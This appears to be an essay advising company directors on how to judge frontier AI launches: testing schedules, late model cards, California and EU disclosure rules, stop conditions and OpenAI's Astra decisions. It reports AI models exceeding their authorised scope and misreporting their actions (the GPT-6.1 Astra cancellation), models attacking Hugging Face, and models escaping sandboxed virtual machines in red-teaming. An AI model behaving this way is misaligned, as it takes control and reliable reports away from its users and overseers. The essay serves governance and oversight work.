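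The newspaper's sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for some tests, which means training them further to see how dangerous a determined person could make them. This takes special datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. The company had also run tests on checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

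OpenAI answered that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time for them. It said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required steps such as fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

A board could test the claim about checkpoints with fairly little effort by having staff rerun a sample of the tests on both versions. If the scores match, "nearly identical" is probably fair for the abilities in the sample. The claim about automation is harder to judge because it is true of some tests and irrelevant to others. A script can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but if a biologist has to read the answers, automation doesn't shorten the reading.

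METR soon supported part of the newspaper's story on the record. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", using only simple scaffolds. It said that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, so the short testing period probably led to results that understated what o3 could do.

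A deadline can also limit what reviewers may recommend. Later in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose files anyone can download, to see whether a malicious actor could make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines treated a recommendation as in scope only if staff could carry it out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. This limit probably made the advice more practical, but it also ruled out any test that needed a month, however important, even though OpenAI could not recall the model after release. If reviewers worked under such a limit, a director should ask what they would have recommended without it.

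Outside testers can have only days with a model even when its launch is delayed by weeks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra and released it nearly four weeks later, but Apollo Research had only three days with the model. Outside testers may get more time if they start early, but then they test an earlier version. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints.

These figures measure different things, so they don't establish that testing time has steadily declined. People who tested GPT-4 remember having six months, the week for GPT-4o covers one set of evaluations, and one outside organisation had three days with Astra. A director comparing a launch with the previous one should check that both figures cover the same work.

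### What fits into 24 days, and into 7

An invented schedule shows what a short testing period leaves out, though a real release might need far more time. Suppose automated tests take 3 days, expert red-teaming 10, fixes 5, retesting 3 and the report 3. These steps take 24 days if done one after another. An outside laboratory also needs 14 days for its own test and can start on day 3.

| Work | In 24 days | In 7 days |
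|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Days 1–3 | Days 1–3 |
| Expert red-teaming | Days 4–13 | Days 1–4, alongside the automated tests |
| Fixes | Days 14–18 | None |
| Retesting | Days 19–21 | None |
| Report | Days 22–24 | Days 5–7 |
| Outside test | Days 3–16 | Days 3–7, stopped after 5 of its 14 days |

The outside laboratory finishes testing on day 16 of the 24-day plan, but the fixes aren't ready until day 18, so it tests the model as it was before the fixes. Its findings also arrive when engineers have only two of their five days left. Management could truthfully tell the board that an outside laboratory had tested the model for two weeks, even though nobody outside the company had seen the release candidate.

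Starting the outside test after the fixes would solve this problem but add 11 days. The laboratory would work from day 19 to day 32, and the report would be ready on day 35. Alternatively, inviting the laboratory back for the three days of retesting would let it check its own findings on the fixed version without lengthening the schedule, but someone has to arrange this in advance.

The plan also assumes that every fix works. If the retest fails, another round of fixing and retesting takes 8 days, and the report is ready on day 32 instead of day 24. A launch on day 25 leaves no time for a second round, or for the advisory group and the directors to read the report.

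In seven days, the team can still run all of the automated tests and four days of red-teaming if it does both at once. It has no time to fix anything, because one cycle of automated tests, fixes and retesting takes 11 days, even without red-teaming or writing the report. If the red team finds a serious problem on day 4, the company can accept the risk, delay the launch, release something narrower, or fall back on an older version, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-4o.

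More staff would shorten some of this work. Twice as many red-teamers might do ten days' work in five, and engineers can begin fixing the first problems while others look for more. But some fixes require further training, and testers can't retest a fix until it is finished.

### Is time a useful measure?

Many engineers would object that the number of days is a poor measure of testing. A good team with the right tools can learn more in three days than a weak one can in three months, and a board that asks only about duration may get longer tests that are no better. The preparedness representative made a similar argument when he called GPT-4o's week of testing sufficient. His team had rehearsed, so it spent little of the week setting up.

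The Raine lawsuit contains a good example for this side, although the family uses it against OpenAI. The family infers from GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question at a time, without following up. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions that way. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. The tests may have differed in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But if the family is right about the original method, six months of testing with single questions would have produced the same perfect score. Lack of time was also not the main problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, since the company had no test for sycophancy.

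In the ZDNET article, Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, said that more time to investigate AI systems was important but that truly independent access mattered more. He reasoned that no internal team has the expertise and languages to find all the flaws in a system that so many people use.

I think the objection is right about long periods and wrong about very short ones.

A very short testing period can prove that certain work did not happen, but a long one proves little, since the testers may have had the wrong version or the wrong tests. In the invented example, a director who knows only that testing lasted seven days can tell that nobody fixed and retested anything.

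Time matters most in the search for problems that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to find a certain flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 95% after six months and 11% after a week. If automation made the search ten times as fast, the chance after a week would rise to 69%, but the company would still be more likely to miss the flaw than it was with six months and the old tools.

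If management says that automation has made testing faster, the board should ask how the company used the time saved. A company that cut its scripted tests from three weeks to three days could have given red-teamers the other 18 days or launched 18 days earlier. Both choices are consistent with Heidecke's "good balance", but only the first makes the testing more thorough.

### The dates to ask for

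A director can check most of this with a short list of dates, which the team should already have:

- **When engineers froze the release candidate.** Testing before this date was on some other version, and management should count it separately.
- **When each test started and finished, and on which version.** The log should include interruptions. In summer 2026, for example, Anthropic said that it had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
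- **When anyone last changed the model, its safeguards or its settings.** If this was after the last test, someone should explain in writing why the results still apply.
- **When leaders first set the launch date, and why they chose it.** A date set before the release candidate existed isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't have been based on that version's results.
- **What would have moved the launch date.** Management should write this down before testing starts, with the name of the person who could order the delay.

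These dates are most useful when a director compares them. Suppose a launch paper describes "three months of testing" for a model due out on June 1. The log shows that leaders set the release date on February 20 and testing began on March 1. Engineers froze the release candidate on May 20, the last test ended on May 27, and someone changed the safeguards on May 29. Testing did last about three months, but the release candidate had at most a week of it, and nobody tested the safeguards that the public would get. A director can see this without technical knowledge and ask for a retest before the vote.

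The last item on the list is the hardest to answer convincingly, because almost any executive will say that a serious finding would have delayed the launch. Past behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI could point to Astra, which it delayed on August 7, 2026 over concerns about hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was rolling out about a month later. If management can't name any launch it postponed because of a test result, the directors should ask what the worst finding was before each of the last few releases, and why the date stayed the same.

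## Model cards published after launch

Companies keep their testing logs private, so the model card is usually the fullest public account of the tests. Several companies have published the card weeks or months after launching the model, and some have launched a model without one.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces model cards to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model, covering its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Cards for frontier models now contain much more. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), for example, covers the model's training and availability and gives scores for coding, office work, AI research, hacking, biology, jailbreaks, refusals and sycophancy. It also states that, unless otherwise noted, its results are for "the final deployed checkpoint", and directors should look for the same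 statement in any draft card.

A company that publishes a model card at launch must have written down some results by then. If the card comes out later, an outsider can't tell whether the company had finished the tests but not written them up, launched before finishing them, or got unwelcome results and wanted time to rerun a test or soften the wording.

When a model card is published after launch, a director can check whether the testing was also late by comparing the card with the internal report as it stood on the day of the decision. If both contain the same tests and scores, only the writing was late. If the card includes a biology test that the internal report lacks, the company approved the launch without that result. If a bad score in the internal report is missing from the card, the director should ask who left it out and why. Because staff keep updating these reports, the easiest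 way to be sure of having the right version is to file a copy with the board papers before the vote.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. In July 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish a report for each significant new model more powerful than the current frontier, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newsletter Transformer argued that the White House promise clearly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google was advertising it as state of the art. It added that without a card, outsiders had "no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations".

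On April 2, Google DeepMind told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Around the same time, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a card because it considered the release "experimental", and that it planned to publish one once the model was generally available. Google later called the model a "preview", but the public could use it under either label, and the company was offering it widely to American college students.

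Google published the six-page card on April 16, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked details of red-teaming. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations he considered possible: Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished but decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. The second explanation fits what Doshi had said, but Bankston could not rule out the first. An Alphabet director could have done so by reading the internal report from March 25.

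Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised to publish a fuller report when it released the final version, but only "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might not publish separate results for versions it had trained further for purposes such as coding, even though these can behave very differently from the original. A longer technical report came out in June.

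In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish evaluation reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

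Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It did not say when the institute did its testing, and *Time* reported that Google had given the institute access only after the public release. Google's statement was accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the institute had checked the model before release. A director who finds a sentence like this in a launch paper should ask when each tester did its testing.

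### Other late and missing cards

Google's delay was far from the longest.

| Model | Launch | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
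| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days |

The *Washington Post* reported on GPT-4o's week of testing before OpenAI published the model's card. OpenAI published the card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, when it extended the tool to more subscribers. It had earlier given the publication Transformer some information about the tool's safety tests on request.

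OpenAI decided not to write a model card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limits. Without a card for GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed those limits.

When xAI, now SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4, it said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). A year later it launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8. The next day, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that the model still had no card. The card SpaceXAI later published compared Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on AI research tasks. OpenAI had released Sol to the public on July 9, so SpaceXAI probably ran at least the Sol tests after launching Grok 4.5.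 Grok's scores may be older, and only the company's records would show when staff produced them.

Some model cards don't give enough information to work out how long after launch they were published. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives its date only as May 2026 and says Google may update it. The earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it provides more essential information than Google's previous cards did.

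### What the rules require at release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has made reporting on new frontier models a legal duty, where it had been a voluntary promise. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card with this information meets the requirement. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

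Calling a release a "preview" doesn't remove this duty. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company would have a weak case for using that exception for an "experimental" release if anyone with an account could use the model for ordinary work. It would have a stronger one for a restricted preview, such as the one in June 2026, when OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, so that the government could assess it.

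The size of the fine matters less to directors than the rule that they may not knowingly let a company break the law. A director who votes for a launch knowing that the required report won't be ready may be breaking that rule. Before the vote, someone should confirm that the report exists and will come out no later than the model.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that has signed its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents its tests and safeguards. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it promptly provides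 an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after launch, which would have missed even this extended deadline by a day.

A company sends its European report to the regulator and has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so it could comply in Europe while its public model card was late. A board should therefore ask about the report and the card separately. OpenAI uses a single kind of report for both California and Europe and publishes details in its system cards. For models covered by the EU's rules, it also considers every six months whether the report needs updating, and updates it sooner if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risks.

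New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a transparency report before or at deployment, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

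SpaceXAI is using the First Amendment to challenge a different California law, which covers the disclosure of training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger all three states' safety reports. A lawyer opposing the suit expects the courts to lean towards California, and a board would be unwise to plan a launch around a win for SpaceXAI.

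### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused two developers of possible breaches, but only the Grok 4.5 case concerns a late report. In July 2026, the group argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by launching the model without a transparency report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the argument without a reply from the company. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53, but publishing a framework is a separate duty from publishing a report on each model. A card dated July 14 would not meet a July 8 deadline unless SpaceXAI had already published the required information elsewhere.

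The Midas Project's first complaint, in February, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had used the safety report released with the model to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. If a draft card explains why a rule does not apply to the model, the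 board should see both the explanation and the original rule before it votes.

In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published Astra's card on launch day, with a long section on alignment. But its Frontier Governance Framework says the company estimates how severe and how probable harm from loss of control would be, and the card's misbehaviour rates are not quite the same as those estimates. A director can avoid this sort of dispute by having someone check the draft card against each promise in the company's published policies.

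These are a campaign group's allegations, not findings by a regulator. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law in August after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why a punctual card also needs version control

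OpenAI revised Astra's card on September 9, 22 and 29, so "the Astra system card" could refer to any of four versions. The third replaced HealthBench scores that came from a misconfigured test. A director who hears of such an error should ask what the right score is and which other tests used the same configuration.

Other revisions affected how to interpret the results. On September 9, OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training Astra. The timing matters because a good score means less if the test resembles something the model practised. OpenAI also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about the way they will be graded, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On September 22, it added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations. By the end of the month, the card also had appendices on two other models and on "dots", always-on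 agents that run on Astra.

OpenAI listed these changes in a log at the top of the card, which is good practice. Changes to the figures in its launch announcement were harder to follow. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs them from archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra hallucinated about 66% less often than Sol on the first pair of numbers and about 79% less often on the second, so a director who quoted the improvement could have been wrong by the next day.

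OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and test run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on evaluations at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes because test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Readers need that number to judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is more than chance.

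A board can deal with most of this by requiring a version number and date on every draft of the card, and a list of changes with a reason and a name for each. The launch paper should cite the version it used. If staff later correct a figure the directors relied on, they should tell the directors directly, since few directors will reread a system card to look for changes.

### The case for late or short cards

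Companies have some fair reasons to publish late. The people who write the card are often the people who run the tests, so writing it takes time away from testing. An experimental model may change within weeks, which would make a detailed card out of date. Publishing red-team results can also help attackers. In 2025, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, opposed even a requirement to share such results with the government, saying it could "inadvertently create significant security risks". And a company that had to write a full report on every minor model might produce many reports that go unread.

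Lack of time is a weaker reason to delay a model card than it seems, because whoever approves the launch needs a written account of the results anyway, and the card can be an edited version of that account. If editing takes three weeks, the company can publish a shorter version first. The company should update the card when the model changes, but users still need a card at launch because they face the risks of the version they are using.

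Companies have good reason to leave out some details, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard, but an attacker learns little from a list of tests, dates and failure rates. SB 53 lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets and security, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Directors are entitled to see the unredacted information.

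The model card for a minor model can be short. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have published a page listing the tests it ran and explaining why the earlier results for GPT-4o did or did not still apply. The label "not a frontier model" describes a model relative to the company's best one, but users need to know what the model itself can do.

A company can meet a strict deadline by publishing a thin card, so directors should ask to see the draft card with the launch paper. If management wants more time for the full card, it can publish a dated summary at launch that lists the version tested, the most serious findings and any unfinished tests. If the team can't write that summary by launch day, directors should ask what the people who approved the release read before approving it.

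## Approving, attaching conditions or refusing

After reading the results, the findings, the safety case and the draft card, directors can approve the release, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The decision will be much easier if they and management agreed before the tests began which results would stop the launch.

### Writing the stop conditions first

A bad test result that arrives a week before a launch rarely looks decisive. Someone will point out that the test was harsh, that the previous model did worse, or that a fix is nearly ready, and all of this may be true. Directors who have to decide then whether a 3% failure rate is too high will be advised mostly by people who want to launch. If the board has already set a limit of 2%, those people have to ask it to raise the limit, which is harder and leaves a record. An agreed limit also helps the engineer who ran the test, because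 reporting that the model exceeded it takes less courage than arguing for a delay against their own managers.

A usable condition needs a measure, a limit, and a named person who acts when a result crosses the limit. In August 2026, OpenAI described a good one for its own training and testing. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

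Launch conditions can follow the same pattern. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. A director can ask what these thresholds are and when staff set them. Many companies also promise to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before they have adequate protections, which METR lists among the common elements of safety policies. Such promises are usually too general to determine whether a particular launch should go ahead.

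| What management might offer | A usable version |
|---|---|
| "We will delay if the agent is unreliable" | If the agent exceeds its permissions in more than 1 of 300 runs, the head of safety withdraws the launch date |
| "We will respond quickly to jailbreaks" | If staff take more than 24 hours to block a new jailbreak in any drill, the head of security keeps the model away from outside developers |
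| "We will consider outside findings" | If a severe outside finding has no retest by June 8, the committee chair postpones the vote |

The limit is 1 in 300 because the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1.6% after one failure in 300 independent runs and about 2.1% after two. A board that wants to be fairly confident that the rate is below 2% therefore has to stop the launch at the second failure.

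Fixed limits can also stop an acceptable model. If a board sets 20 independent limits, and an acceptable model has a 5% chance of crossing each one through bad luck, the model will cross at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Crossing a limit should therefore suspend the launch pending an investigation, not automatically end the project. A short list of important limits will produce fewer false alarms than a long one.

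A list of conditions can't cover dangers that nobody has imagined. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, so it had no score on which to set a limit. A board can add a general condition that the committee will hear, before release, about any serious failure the list doesn't cover. If a limit turns out to be wrong, for instance because the test was broken, the board can change it, as long as the record shows who asked for the change and why.

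### When a rival releases first

Management may ask the board to accept weaker safeguards because a competitor has released a comparable model without them. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause allowing this. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

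In February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

This argument has some merit, because a careful company may protect very few people by withholding dangerous help that is already easy to get elsewhere, and may lose customers to a careless one. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, until none of them keeps its safeguards. The OpenAI clause is meant to prevent this by requiring, among other conditions, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. That requirement alone doesn't stop the overall risk from rising.

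Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a company's model for dangerous help, and 2% of them, or 20, get it. The other 980 try a rival's model, where 20% succeed, adding 196 for a total of 216. If the company relaxes its safeguards so that 10% succeed, its model helps 100 people, the rival's helps 180 of the remaining 900, and the total rises to 280. The company's model still gives dangerous help half as often as the rival's, but 30% more people get it overall. The total would stay the same only if the rival's model helped everyone who asked.

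A director should ask management for these numbers, even as rough estimates, and for the name and version of the rival model. OpenAI's clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, so a press release or a benchmark score is not enough. Someone should have tested the rival's model and checked whether the dangerous ability is available to ordinary users or only to vetted customers. The board should also know which safeguard management wants to relax and what would lead management to restore it, since the rival may fix its model a week later.

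Rivals can affect OpenAI's decision even if nobody invokes the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's careless release could therefore make the same safeguards look better, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

### GPT-6 Astra, slowed and then released

OpenAI made two very different launch decisions in September 2026. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra, which it had slowed down over the summer.

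After OpenAI models other than Astra attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On August 7, because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

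OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model on September 3.

OpenAI's release of Astra was an approval with conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI made Astra stricter with accounts that seemed risky. It also monitored all outside use of Astra with tools, so that classifiers could stop a task if the model seemed to be acting without authority. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which Transformer considered one reason Astra was very hard to control.

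It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If the rule applies only after OpenAI has formally judged a model Critical, OpenAI has a good case that it complied, because it announced that judgement and the safeguards together. If the rule applies as soon as OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability, all development should have stopped on August 7 unless the standard already existed.

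On August 18, many Astra workloads were still on hold, but OpenAI allowed training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the standard and that it had stopped whatever fell short of them. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but most readers would expect a halt to stop more than that.

The framework was also out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical. This didn't break a rule, because OpenAI hadn't promised to update the document first, but the company had to decide on its first Critical model with a policy it already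 considered inadequate.

The wording of the halting rule caused much of this uncertainty. It doesn't define "development", and a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. In August, before the largest training run restarted, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have asked for one signed and dated page setting out the Critical standard. The committee could then have compared that page with the test results on September 1.

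### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled

On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI confirmed the story the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Observers had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

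Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who is told that an agent opened a file without permission can object and limit its access, but may never find out if the agent misreports its actions.

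These results would have weakened both behaviour claims in OpenAI's framework, value alignment and instruction alignment. OpenAI lists lying to a user to appease them as an example of evidence against instruction alignment.

The coverage attributes the cancellation to OpenAI and gives no sign of a board vote. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it, since the framework assigns it to Sam Altman or his delegate. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it. The episode shows that OpenAI's management can refuse a launch even when doing so is somewhat to its own disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence of what the board would have done if management had wanted to go ahead.

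The cancellation was a considerable setback for OpenAI. Jackson pointed out that the news came a day before the company's developer conference, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but thought OpenAI must have noticed that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI has not said publicly how it defined "the bar". If each model had to do at least as well as the one before it, the rule was simple and would have caught GPT-6.1. Such a rule keeps standards from slipping but allows any faults the previous model had. If staff chose the bar after seeing the scores, the cancellation was a sensible judgement that another team might not repeat. A director should ask whether the bar was set before the scores were known, because only a bar set in advance gives much assurance about the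 next launch.

OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same base model while working on these failings. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes stronger isolation for training and testing. OpenAI had used its own models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI then described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

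OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company had at least examined a form of deception before the launch.

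Better containment protects the outside world during training, but it doesn't make a model more truthful with customers. Before approving GPT-6.2, a board would have needed to see the model's scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, alongside the scores of both earlier models. It would also have needed results from new scenarios, because training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, made this point after the cancellation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

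### Should a company decide alone?

In August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these decisions.

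Anthropic's directors should ask how much the filters have to improve, who will measure the improvement, and whether the release pause will continue if a competitor launches something better. Otherwise management could end the pause after almost any improvement.

One company's restraint has limited effect if its rivals carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which may do more good because people can't misuse a model they can't access.

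Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make such decisions. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and those that have fallen behind have the most reason to take risks. Barez also wants independent oversight, because outsiders need to know how a company reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that slowing down "isn't the point" and that governments should set enforceable limits.

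In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for AI companies to act jointly and for governments to change the companies' incentives. It later proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. But it did not specify in its proposal where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

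There is also a case for leaving the decision with the company. Its staff know the model best and can stop a launch within hours, which no regulator could do. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 without any law requiring it to. A government's approval might make a company less careful if executives treated it as proof that the model was safe. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, saw the company's August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that developers should have "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it voluntarily or are required to.

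These arguments are partly compatible, because a company could still refuse to release its own model even with a regulator. They conflict over whether a company should be able to approve a model when nobody outside has the power to object. Jackson's argument is stronger on that point, because the companies most willing to take risks are the least likely to restrain themselves. A board can't solve this problem for the whole industry, but it can refuse to treat a competitor's recklessness as evidence about its own model.

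### Little time, borrowed data and shares

Directors may get 200 pages on a Friday for a vote on Monday. If the board agreed the conditions months earlier, they have less to do that weekend, because they can compare each result with its limit and read closely where the two conflict. A director who hasn't had enough time should vote to postpone rather than abstain, because abstaining helps management at a company where a launch goes ahead unless the board objects.

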